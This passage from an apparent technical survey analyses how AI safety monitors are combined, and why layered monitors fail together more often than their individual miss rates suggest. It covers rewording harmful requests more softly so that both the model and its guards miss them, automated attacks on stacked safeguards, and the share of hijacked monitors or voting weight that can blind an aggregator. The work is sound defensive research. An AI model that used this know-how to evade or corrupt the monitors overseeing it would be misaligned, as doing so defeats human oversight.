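Most of the attacks in the last section relied on how an aggregation rule handles disagreement between monitors. An attacker who gets every monitor to score a request as harmless does not need a flaw in the rule, because no sensible rule flags a request that every monitor passes. The attacker also does not have to choose which monitor to target, since one rewrite of the request can lower every score.

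An input that misleads several monitors at once can further reduce the minimum effort needed to fool a sufficient set. In the five-monitor example, if every rewrite that fools the best monitor also fools a weaker one, fooling both takes effort $a$ instead of $a + c$. The protection from using several monitors therefore depends on how often they miss the same items.

### The joint miss rate

Let $m_1$ equal 1 when the first monitor misses a harmful item and 0 when it catches it, and define $m_2$ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the two miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $m_1 m_2$ equals 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives

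$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \operatorname{cov}(m_1, m_2).$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, $s_1$ and $s_2$. A quantity that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful items and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The joint miss rate is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%. An operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 1%. The second monitor is still worth having because it catches 45% of what the first one misses, though the operator would have expected it to catch 90%.

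Adding more monitors may barely help when their misses are correlated. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks could have a correlation of 0.5 between their misses because one attack in 19 fools every monitor and each monitor independently misses 5% of the rest. Both monitors then miss the same attack 5.5% of the time. A third monitor of this kind lowers the joint miss rate to 5.3%, and no number of them can bring it below 5.26%, the share of attacks that fool every monitor. If the misses were fully independent, three monitors with the same 10% miss rate would all miss only 0.1% of attacks.

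The formula gives the miss rate of a rule that flags an item if either monitor does. Under a rule that needs both to flag, an item gets through when either one misses it, and correlation lowers the miss rate from 19% to 14.5%. The first rule also benefits when false alarms are correlated, because two monitors that wrongly flag the same harmless items interrupt fewer users than two that flag different ones.

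Correlations between the misses of monitors with unequal miss rates are easy to misread. If one monitor misses 5% of items and another misses 20%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.46, even if the second misses every item the first misses. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore mean that the second monitor misses nearly all the items the first misses.

### Two judges, or a judge and a list of rules

Measured correlations can come close to the 0.5 in this example even without an attack. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested monitors that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. Both missed it in 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

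Larger panels of judges show the same pattern. A common summary is the *effective number* of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and the formula implies that no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither study concerned safety monitoring,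 but an operator who buys judges from several companies should not assume that their errors are independent.

Yang found that the judges' misses overlapped much less with those of a different kind of monitor, a list of 174 text patterns that uses no language model. The patterns missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, about the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' earlier finding that a probe and a text classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two classifiers did.

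A monitor's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a panel. When Yang extended the list with patterns for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. But the extended list caught no additional harmful actions that a panel of three judges had missed. On one of the three sets of actions, all four judges in the study had caught every harmful action that the new patterns caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions but still caught a few that the judges let through.

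None of these actions came from an attacker who knew the patterns, and such an attacker could write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the list missed 53% of harmful actions in a domain that its patterns did not cover. Yang states that the near-independence is a property of the test sets and does not protect against an attack aimed at what both members miss.

### Seven monitors and softer wording

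Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, looked for shared failures among monitors for chatbots, again without an attacker. Karne had a language model write each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness without changing its aim. Two human annotators checked a sample and judged that the aim had survived in at least 97% of cases. The protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest form and 340 in their softest.

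Karne then tested seven monitors on the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. A monitor matters most for these requests because the model no longer refuses them itself. The seven were four text guards, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The best, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests, and the worst, Llama Guard 3, missed 321.

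Combining monitors helped less than it first appeared to. When each monitor kept its own threshold, the best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. Karne therefore tightened the thresholds until each combination flagged no more than 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Monitors, at a total false positive rate of 1% | Requests missed, out of 344 |
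|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 153 |
| WildGuard alone | 177 |
| Both, flagging if either does | 163 |
| Both, averaging their scores | 133 |
| All seven, flagging if any does | 184 |

The pair in the table was the best of all 21 under the either-flags rule, so no pair beat the best single monitor under that rule. Averaging the two scores beat the best single monitor for this pair only. Before averaging, Karne converted each score to its rank among the scores of ordinary prompts to make the two monitors' scales comparable. The differences at the top of the table are small, and the 95% interval for the 163 runs from 145 to 180. The last row shows a clearer difference, with all seven monitors together catching fewer of these requests than the best one alone.

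Correlated errors explain only part of this. If the two monitors in the table had missed requests independently, they would have missed 149 together, only slightly fewer than the best one missed alone. The thresholds had a larger effect, because each monitor needed a stricter threshold for flagging requests to keep the pair's false positive rate at 1%. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their errors were independent, but most of them only modestly more.

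That does not make the monitors independent in general. All 344 requests became harder to recognise as their wording softened, so the main thing the monitors have in common was already built into the selection. Karne's flag rates for the full set of 647 show how this shared difficulty produces a correlation. WildGuard missed 46% of the softest versions and Qwen3Guard missed 60%, while each missed about 1% of the bluntest. If a test set mixes the two kinds equally and the guards err independently within each kind, their overall miss rates are 23.5% and 30.5%. Independence across the whole set would give a joint miss rate of 7.2%, the product of those rates. Their joint miss rate is instead $\tfrac12(0.46 \times 0.60 + 0.01 \times 0.01)$, or 13.8%, which is a correlation of 0.34 that arises only because the same wording makes both guards' tasks harder.

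An experiment inside Qwen3Guard supports this explanation. Karne computed the average change in the guard's activations from soft to blunt versions of a request, then added that change while the guard read a soft version. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. Adding a change computed the same way from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard apparently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne also found that the protected model's internal reading of harm fell as the wording softened, which would explain why the model and its monitors fail on the same requests.

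If the shared weakness comes from training, further training may remove it. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, recalibrating each version to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training examples | Soft harmful requests caught | Softly worded harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
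| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% |

The guard in the third row had learned to treat soft wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples at every level corrected most of this. The last version missed about 6% of the test requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, compared with 78% for the original guard. Its average detection rate on 24 other benchmarks rose from 44% to 55%. But it also flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a programming question, up from 0.4%.

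Retraining one monitor therefore helped far more than combining seven. However, the test requests came from the same rewriting procedure as the training requests, and nobody attacked the retrained monitor. Retraining all the monitors on the same rewrites might also give them a new shared weakness.

### Weak defences against an adaptive attacker

Image recognition researchers had studied combined defences under attack several years earlier. In that field, attackers make tiny changes to an image so that a neural network misclassifies it, and many defences try to detect such images. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak detectors make a strong one. They combined three detectors that other researchers had proposed separately, flagging an image if any detector did, and tested the combination against an attacker who knew all three.

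The attack needed an average change of 0.11 without any detector and 0.18 with all three, measured as a Euclidean distance with each pixel value scaled from 0 to 1. The second change is 60% larger, but still too small for a person to notice.

To find out why, He and colleagues built images to fool one detector at a time and tested them on the others. The table names each detector after its first author.

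| Images built to fool | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

The overlap is uneven. Feinman's detector stopped at most 8% of the images built to fool either of the others, so it added little to them. They stopped about 80% of the images built to fool Feinman's, so each would add much to it. An operator deciding which monitor to drop needs both rates, because a single correlation figure would not show this difference.

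He and colleagues also attacked two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. One combined a generalist classifier with specialists in the classes that attackers most often confuse. Fooling it took 81% more change to the image than fooling an ordinary classifier. The other compared the classifier's answers on the original image and two simplified copies. On handwritten digits, fooling it took 23% more change than fooling its stronger part alone. Combining defences therefore sometimes forced the attacker to change the image more, but the attack on each defence succeeded on every image tested.

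Later researchers tried to make ensemble members fail in different ways. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) measures how similar the most damaging small changes to an image are across members, and trains the members to reduce that similarity. *ATHENA* (2020) argues, contrary to He and colleagues, that a sufficiently diverse set of weak defences can be robust. Each of its members receives the image after a different transformation, such as a rotation or a blur.

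*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tested a system of this type with 72 transformations and separated the effect of the transformations from that of having many members. Some transformations, such as flips and rotations, are reversible, while others, such as compression and added noise, irreversibly destroy information. Among members with reversible transformations, an image built to fool one member fooled another about 60% of the time, and a standard attack on a single member cut the whole system's accuracy to 33%. With irreversible transformations, accuracy stayed at around 50%, and adding more of these members made little difference.

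This qualifies the 2017 result without overturning it. Combining defences can add some robustness, but Liao and colleagues traced the gain to what individual members did to the input, not to the number of members. The equivalent among monitors would be one that reads something the attacker's rewrite does not carry over, though the analogy with image transformations is loose.

### Three quantities that operators confuse

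The correlation in the formula at the start of this section should not be estimated by attacking each monitor, recording which harmful requests get through, and correlating the records. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that this measures the wrong thing, because an adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each monitor and the records do not concern the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities.

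| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests succeed | Whether the same requests are obtainable past each safeguard |
| Joint failure on one input | Give the same prompts to every safeguard | The correlation $\rho$ in the formula |
| Success against the assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards together | What the operator actually faces |

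These three quantities are not interchangeable. Two monitors might both be fooled on every harmful request, but by different prompts, each of which the other monitor would catch. The first quantity would then be high and the second low. The third can differ from both, because when members run in sequence, earlier ones may change what later ones see.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model that is easy to misuse. Five can block a prompt: an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes, a filter for improbable text and a simple statistic for odd characters. The other two change how the model answers. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other answers several slightly altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote. The attacks came from an automated search that used knowledge of the defence to try to elicit 100 harmful behaviours.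 An attack succeeded only if it got past all the safeguards in the test and produced a harmful answer.

**Shared vulnerable behaviours.** For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. As a control, two independent runs of the same attack with no safeguard present correlated at 0.620, because some behaviours are easier to draw out of the model than others. No pair exceeded this level by more than 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread of the three estimates behind it. Adjusting for how easily each behaviour could be obtained from the bare model reduced the pairs' average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. As with Karne's softer wording, the safeguards were correlated mainly because the same items were hard for all of them. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the safeguards' designs make them fail together, but it does not show that they are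 independent.

The second quantity, joint failure on one input, came from giving every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Some correlations reached 1.000 because the text filter and one of the probes blocked none of the prompts, so their failures always matched each other's and those of an unprotected model. Four of the seven safeguards let through at least 770 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts on the unprotected model, since otherwise two safeguards that block nothing appear to share a weakness.

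The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 3.0% with the guard model alone, and 2.3% with all seven safeguards in place, so the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Individual measurements of the other six safeguards predicted that together they would admit 47.3% of attacks, but they admitted 57.3%. The best of the six admitted 64.7% alone, so stacking them helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. None of the four pairs tested together did better than its stronger member.

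The stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, while the unprotected model refused only 8. At least one safeguard refused 60 of those 83 when run alone. No safeguard refused the other 23 on its own, and the stack apparently refused them because the two safeguards that change the model's answers interacted with each other and with the rest. An operator who combined only the scores of separate monitors would avoid that interaction.

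To see whether these results depended on the attacker, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with a second family of attacks, in which a language model rewrites its own requests. The second family tried a median of 24 candidates per behaviour, while the first tried 720.

| Safeguard in place | Attack success, first family | Attack success, second family |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
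| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Each of the other five | 65–75% | 19–24% |

With a thirtieth of the attempts, the second family of attacks did worse against everything except the guard model. Its success rate was 19% with the guard and 22% with no safeguard, so the guard, which had seemed indispensable, gave little measurable protection against this attacker. The most effective safeguard against the second family was the one that had been useless against the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a member's strength and its correlation with other members depend on the attacker and the protected model as well as on the safeguards.

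The method worked less well on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. The attack succeeded so rarely that the control correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for any comparison. The six safeguards together were again weaker than predicted from their individual results, letting through 6.3% of attacks instead of 1.3%. Both models are small and several years old, and the tests covered only single requests, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

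### What this does to learned weights

An aggregator trained on ordinary data learns how often its monitors err on that data and which of them err on the same inputs, but an attack can change both.

One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests but none of the attacked ones, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. With the error rates on plain requests, the log-odds formula for unequal error rates says a "safe" vote should subtract $\ln(0.99/0.11)$, or 2.2, from the evidence of harm. Under attack, the vote should subtract almost nothing, because the probe votes "safe" on every attacked request as well as on nearly all harmless ones. An aggregator with weights from plain requests would still subtract 2.2 each time, enough to cancel a moderately confident alarm from another monitor.

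A change in correlation can do as much damage even when every monitor's detection rate stays the same. Suppose an attack makes the four weaker monitors in the five-monitor example fail together. Each still catches 70% of items, but all four now catch the same 70% and miss the same 30%.

| Harmful items detected | Independent errors | Four weaker monitors fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 91.7% | 70.0% |
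| Simple majority | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Monitor A alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The weighted vote counts the four weaker monitors as four separate pieces of evidence, with a combined weight of 3.389 against A's 2.197. Under the attack they are only one piece of evidence, with a weight of 0.847, so the best rule would be to follow A alone. An operator who tracks each monitor's detection rate separately would see no change in any of the five, even as the system's miss rate more than tripled.

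A stacked model can learn to discount monitors that repeat each other, but only if they do so in its training data. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) similarly points out that researchers developed and evaluated measures of diversity without an attacker, and that assumptions that hold for ordinary inputs may not hold for adversarial ones.

Better weights also cannot supply evidence that the members lack. Kohli compared the nine judges' accuracy with the accuracy nine independent judges would achieve. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable raters, closed at most 11% of the gap, even when these methods had access to the correct answers. On the main dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

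Training an aggregator on known attacks helps only to the extent that future attacks resemble them. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) describe a weighted vote of several LLM judges, developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They searched a grid of weights and thresholds for the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Their labelled set had 770 harmless prompts from real public-service chatbots and 159 attacks, all from a single automated method. Some pairs of judges did slightly better than single judges, but performance often fell with more judges. Even where the weights helped, attacks from one method can reveal only the correlations that method produces. The two attack families in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study would have led to opposite conclusions about the guard model, so an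 operator needs to estimate miss rates and correlations separately for each kind of attack before trusting one set of weights for all.

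## How many compromised monitors a vote can survive

The attacks in the last section changed the text that monitors read, but an attacker who has hijacked a monitor doesn't need to. Research on such compromised members, called Byzantine, dates to the early 1980s and gives exact limits on how many a voting rule can tolerate. The limits are tighter when honest members make mistakes, and tighter still when one member has much more weight than the others.

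### Why generals need 3f+1 and an aggregator only 2f+1

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around a city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, it is the order he sent.

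Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". He can't tell which of them is lying. If it is the other lieutenant, the commander is loyal and must be obeyed, so he has to attack whenever he hears this pair of messages. But a treacherous commander can send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other. The two loyal lieutenants then each follow the order they received and do opposite things.

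A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received and then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two correct versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions, so they reach the same result.

In general, tolerating $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ generals. If $3f$ were enough, three generals could each simulate $f$ generals and so tolerate one traitor among the three, which is impossible. The bound no longer applies if the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. A lieutenant then cannot misquote the commander, and a commander who sends conflicting orders leaves signed proof of it.

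Monitors usually report to a single aggregator, so a hijacked monitor has no opportunity to tell different recipients different things. If the honest monitors also agree with each other, $2f+1$ are enough. To see why, suppose the aggregator flags an item when at least $k$ of $n$ monitors do. If $f$ hijacked monitors stay silent about a harmful item, the remaining $n-f$ must still reach $k$. If the $f$ hijacked monitors flag a harmless item, they must fall short of $k$ on their own. So

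$$n - f \ge k \quad\text{and}\quad k \ge f+1, \qquad\text{which requires}\quad n \ge 2f+1.$$

An operator worried only about silenced monitors can set $k=1$ and needs just $f+1$ monitors. But one hijacked monitor can then block the whole service, and ordinary false alarms add up because any single monitor can raise a flag.

*Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020), a study of machines that solve a problem together, contains the same contrast. It assumes that fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine if a trusted server collects their reports, but requires fewer than a third if the machines must do the server's work themselves. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), most research on the server-based design assumes that the server is honest. Likewise, none of the limits below hold if the attacker controls the monitors'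 aggregator.

The stricter bound can also apply again if an operator runs several copies of the aggregator, perhaps in different data centres, that must reach the same verdict. A hijacked monitor could send a high score to one copy and a low score to another. If monitors signed their scores, the copies could compare them and detect this.

### When honest monitors err

The $2f+1$ rule assumes that every honest monitor is right. Suppose instead that each honest monitor is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that compromised monitors always vote for the wrong answer. For a majority vote of five monitors to be correct, at least three honest monitors must then be right.

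| Hijacked members, out of 5 | Verdict correct, $p = 0.9$ | Verdict correct, $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 83.7% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

If two of five monitors are hijacked and the other three are each 70% accurate, a majority vote is wrong about two thirds of the time, even though the hijacked monitors are a minority. Even if the other monitors are each 90% accurate, the vote needs nine monitors in total, including the two hijacked ones, to be right at least 95% of the time.

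Adding monitors does not help if the attacker hijacks the same share of the new ones. Let $\alpha$ be the hijacked share. In a large group, a share $(1-\alpha)p$ of the votes is correct, and a majority needs this to exceed one half:

$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

At 90% accuracy the limit is 44%, and at 70% it is 29%. Only perfect monitors reach the 50% that the $2f+1$ rule promises.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) proves a related result for machines whose honest answers are numbers that agree only roughly. Guaranteeing an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is possible only if leaving out some of the machines moves the honest answer by no more than $\varepsilon$. If this condition holds, an error of at most $2\varepsilon$ is achievable. The guarantee therefore weakens as honest machines disagree more, so it is weak for monitors chosen because they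 respond to different things.

### Five scores, one of them false

An aggregator can combine scores in several ways, which differ in how much one false score can change the result. The *mean* is the ordinary average, and a *weighted mean* multiplies each score by its member's share of the total weight before adding. The *median* is the middle score after sorting. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. To find a *weighted median*, the aggregator sorts the scores, adds up their members' weights from the lowest score upwards, and takes the score at which the running sum reaches half the total weight.

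Statisticians compare such rules by their *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupted members (or of corrupted weight) that can push the result arbitrarily far from its uncorrupted value. One false score can move a mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$ for a group of $n$ members, which approaches zero as the group grows. A trimmed mean that discards $k$ scores at each end breaks at $k+1$ corrupted members. The median breaks when half the members are corrupted, and the weighted median when half the weight is.

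The table applies these rules to one harmful item, using the five monitors from earlier. The log-odds weights are 2.197 for A and 0.847 for each of B, C, D and E. The honest logits for A through E, invented for this example, are 3, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The aggregator flags anything above zero.

| Rule | All honest | A reports −20 | A and B report −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | −3.0 | −7.1 |
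| Weighted mean | 1.9 | −7.1 | −10.2 |
| Trimmed mean, one score off each end | 1.5 | 1.0 | −5.8 |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted median | 2.0 | 0.5 | −20 |

With one false score, both means turn negative, so the item passes under either one. The other three rules still flag it, although the weighted median falls to the lowest honest score. With two false scores, only the median still flags the item.

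A rule that has not broken down can still give the wrong verdict. If the threshold had been 1.2 instead of zero, A's false report would have lowered the median from 1.5 to 1.0 and let the item through. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) makes the same criticism of classical robust statistics, which focused mainly on whether the result stayed finite rather than on how good it was.

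A median gives the same verdicts as a majority vote at the same threshold, so the earlier sections' findings about votes apply to it too. A weighted median likewise gives the same verdicts as a weighted vote, and loses just as much detection when A fails.

### Counting weight instead of members

Hijacked monitors control a weighted vote once they hold more than half of the weight. Monitor A holds 39% and each of the others holds 15%, so an attacker who hijacks A and any other monitor controls the vote with 54%. Two monitors were also enough for an attacker who fools monitors rather than hijacking them. If the votes were weighted equally, the attacker would have to hijack three.

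As with the loss of a single monitor, the gap between the weighted and equal votes depends on the attacker being able to choose which monitors to compromise. Of the ten possible pairs among the five monitors, the four that include A control the weighted vote, while no pair controls an equal vote. Any three monitors other than A hold only 45% of the weight, so if three monitors fail at random, they control the weighted vote in six cases out of ten and the equal vote in all ten.

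If no member has more than a fraction $c$ of the total weight, an attacker needs at least $1/(2c)$ members for full control. That means two members for $c = 0.39$ and three for $c = 0.2$.

Most attackers don't need full control, because honest monitors often disagree. The *margin* for an item is the total weight of the members that flag it minus the total weight of those that do not. A member that switches its vote changes the margin by twice its weight, so hijacked members cannot change the verdict if their combined weight is less than half the margin. When all five monitors flag an item, half the margin is 2.79, and no single member can change the verdict. When A, B and C flag it and D and E do not, half the margin is 1.10. Hijacking A would change that verdict, but hijacking B would not.

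An operator should count how many break-ins a vote can survive, as well as how many hijacked monitors. If three of five monitors run on the same server or call the same outside model, one break-in there may corrupt all three. An equal vote of five can survive two hijacked monitors but not three, so that single break-in could decide the result.

### When votes carry no information

Engineers who combine reports from radio sensors have worked out when a group is too badly compromised for any rule, majority vote or otherwise, to recover the truth. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) calls the central computer that receives the reports "blind" when it can do no better than guess from the base rate.

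The condition takes a few lines. Suppose every sensor flags a share $d$ of harmful items and $h$ of harmless ones. A share $\alpha$ of the sensors is Byzantine, and the central computer does not know which. A Byzantine sensor changes "harmful" to "safe" with probability $a$ and "safe" to "harmful" with probability $b$. A flag then arrives from a randomly chosen sensor with probability

$$\pi_1 = (1-\alpha)d + \alpha\left[(1-a)d + b(1-d)\right]$$

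if the item is harmful. The probability $\pi_0$ for a harmless item is the same with $h$ in place of $d$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\pi_1 - \pi_0 = (d-h)\left[1 - \alpha(a+b)\right].$$

When this difference is zero, flags are equally likely on both kinds of item, so the computer can't use them to distinguish the two. This happens when the share of Byzantine sensors is $\alpha = 1/(a+b)$. The smallest such share is one half, when Byzantine sensors flip every report ($a=b=1$) and each cancels an honest one.

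An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors should flip their reports less often. If 80% of sensors flipped every report, a defender who knew this could have the computer reverse the majority. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, found the same threshold for very large networks and proved that below it, flipping every report does the most damage.

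These sensors do not know the truth. They flip their own readings, so a sensor that has misread an item ends up reporting correctly. Someone who hijacks a monitor and also writes the harmful request has no such handicap. If hijacked members always report the opposite of the truth, the same calculation gives a blinding share of

$$\alpha = \frac{d-h}{1+d-h}.$$

For monitors that are right 90% of the time on both kinds of item, the limit is 44% compromised, and at 70% accuracy it is 29%. A majority vote has the same limits, as shown above, so no rule that uses only anonymous votes can tolerate a larger compromised share.

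The worst attack in this theory can differ from the one an operator fears most. For attackers who do not know the central rule, Kailkhura and colleagues looked for the flips that make individual reports wrong most often. If harmless items outnumber harmful ones by more than $d/h$ to one, the most damaging flips by this measure turn "safe" into "harmful" and leave true alarms alone. For a monitor that catches 90% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, that threshold is 90 to one, and harmful requests are usually rarer than that. An attacker who wants dangerous answers would instead turn "harmful" into "safe", so a defence tuned to the average error rate could be guarding against the wrong attack.

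### Scores can help the operator or the attacker

Results on replacing votes with finer reports seem to contradict each other. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) lets each sensor choose among $M$ levels instead of two and reports a large gain in security as $M$ grows. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sensors are Byzantine and each replaces its reading with one of the other $M-1$ levels at random, all levels arrive equally often only when $1-\alpha = \alpha/(M-1)$, or $\alpha = (M-1)/M$. That fraction is 50% with two levels and 90% with ten.

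*Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) shows that with continuous scores, fewer than half of the sensors may be enough. Applied to monitors, the argument runs as follows. Let an honest monitor's average logit be $g$ higher on harmful items than on harmless ones. Hijacked monitors lower their reports by $D$ on harmful items and raise them by $D$ on harmless ones. The difference that remains in the overall average is

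$$(1-\alpha)g + \alpha(g-2D) = g - 2\alpha D,$$

which is zero at $\alpha = g/(2D)$. If $D$ equals $g$, the attacker needs half of the monitors. If $D$ is five times $g$, a tenth will do.

The two results differ in what the attacker knows. The attacker in the ten-level result knows neither the truth nor the sensors' thresholds, and so can only scramble the scores. The attacker with continuous scores pushes them in the harmful direction as far as the rule allows. Anyone who has taken over a monitor to get a particular request through resembles the second attacker.

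In a weighted average, $\alpha$ is a share of the weight, so A's 39% may be enough by itself. Clipping also helps here by limiting $D$. If honest logits average 2 on harmful items and −2 on harmless ones, $g$ is 4. If the aggregator clips every logit to between −3 and 3, $D$ cannot exceed 5 on average, so the attacker needs at least 40% of the weight, slightly more than A has. Even if harmful and harmless items have the same average score, the operator might still detect suspicious scores with a rule that checks them individually.

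### What it helps to know about the corrupted members

An operator who knew which members were corrupted would ignore them or reverse their votes. Without that knowledge, the best rule depends on how likely each member is to be corrupted and how it would behave if it were. Abrardo and colleagues derived this rule for sensors that report on several items in a row. The rule keeps suspicious sensors and allows for each one being either honest or corrupted. It compares each sensor's whole record with every candidate set of answers and picks the set that fits best.

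The simulations had ten sensors reporting on ten items. In one version, each sensor had a 40% chance of being corrupted. In the other, exactly four were corrupted, and the central computer was given that number but not told which four.

| How often corrupted sensors flip a report | Errors when only the 40% chance is known | Errors when the number is known |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the time | 1.8% | 1.0% |
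| 80% of the time | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Always | 26.6% | 0.1% |

If the computer combining the reports knows how many sensors are compromised, always flipping their reports goes from the most damaging attack to the least damaging. Once the computer can tell the sensors apart, a sensor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because its reports can be reversed. The attacker then does better to flip a random half of the reports, which makes them worthless because the computer can't tell which ones to reverse.

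If ten sensors each have a 40% chance of corruption, more than five are corrupted 17% of the time and exactly five are corrupted 20% of the time. When more than five are corrupted, the computer mistakes them for the uncorrupted majority and is always wrong. When exactly five are corrupted, it can only guess and is wrong half the time. Together, these cases produce the 26.6% error rate.

For an operator with a single set of votes, the same approach becomes a small correction to the log-odds weights. If a member is right with probability $p$ when honest, and has a probability $c$ of being hijacked and then always reversing its vote, its report is right with probability

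$$p' = (1-c)\,p + c\,(1-p),$$

and $p'$ belongs in the formula. This avoids the unrealistic assumption in Wang, Muller and Sun's rule that an honest source never errs. With a 20% chance that A is hijacked and a 5% chance for each of the others, A's weight falls from 2.20 to 1.05 and the others' fall from 0.85 to 0.75. A then has less than twice the weight of each of the others, so the best rule is a simple majority.

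The correction treats break-ins as independent and needs an estimate of $c$, which few operators could support with data. *Anonymous Heterogeneous Distributed Detection* (2018) examines a related loss, which it calls the "price of anonymity", from knowing what kinds of sensor a network contains but not which sensor is which kind. Operators of monitors face only part of this loss, since they know which monitor sent each score but not whether that monitor is compromised.

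### What robustness costs

A median ignores how far the other scores lie from the middle, and in doing so it discards real information. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, work out the cost for a group of monitors that watch AI agents. If $N$ honest scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, then for large $N$

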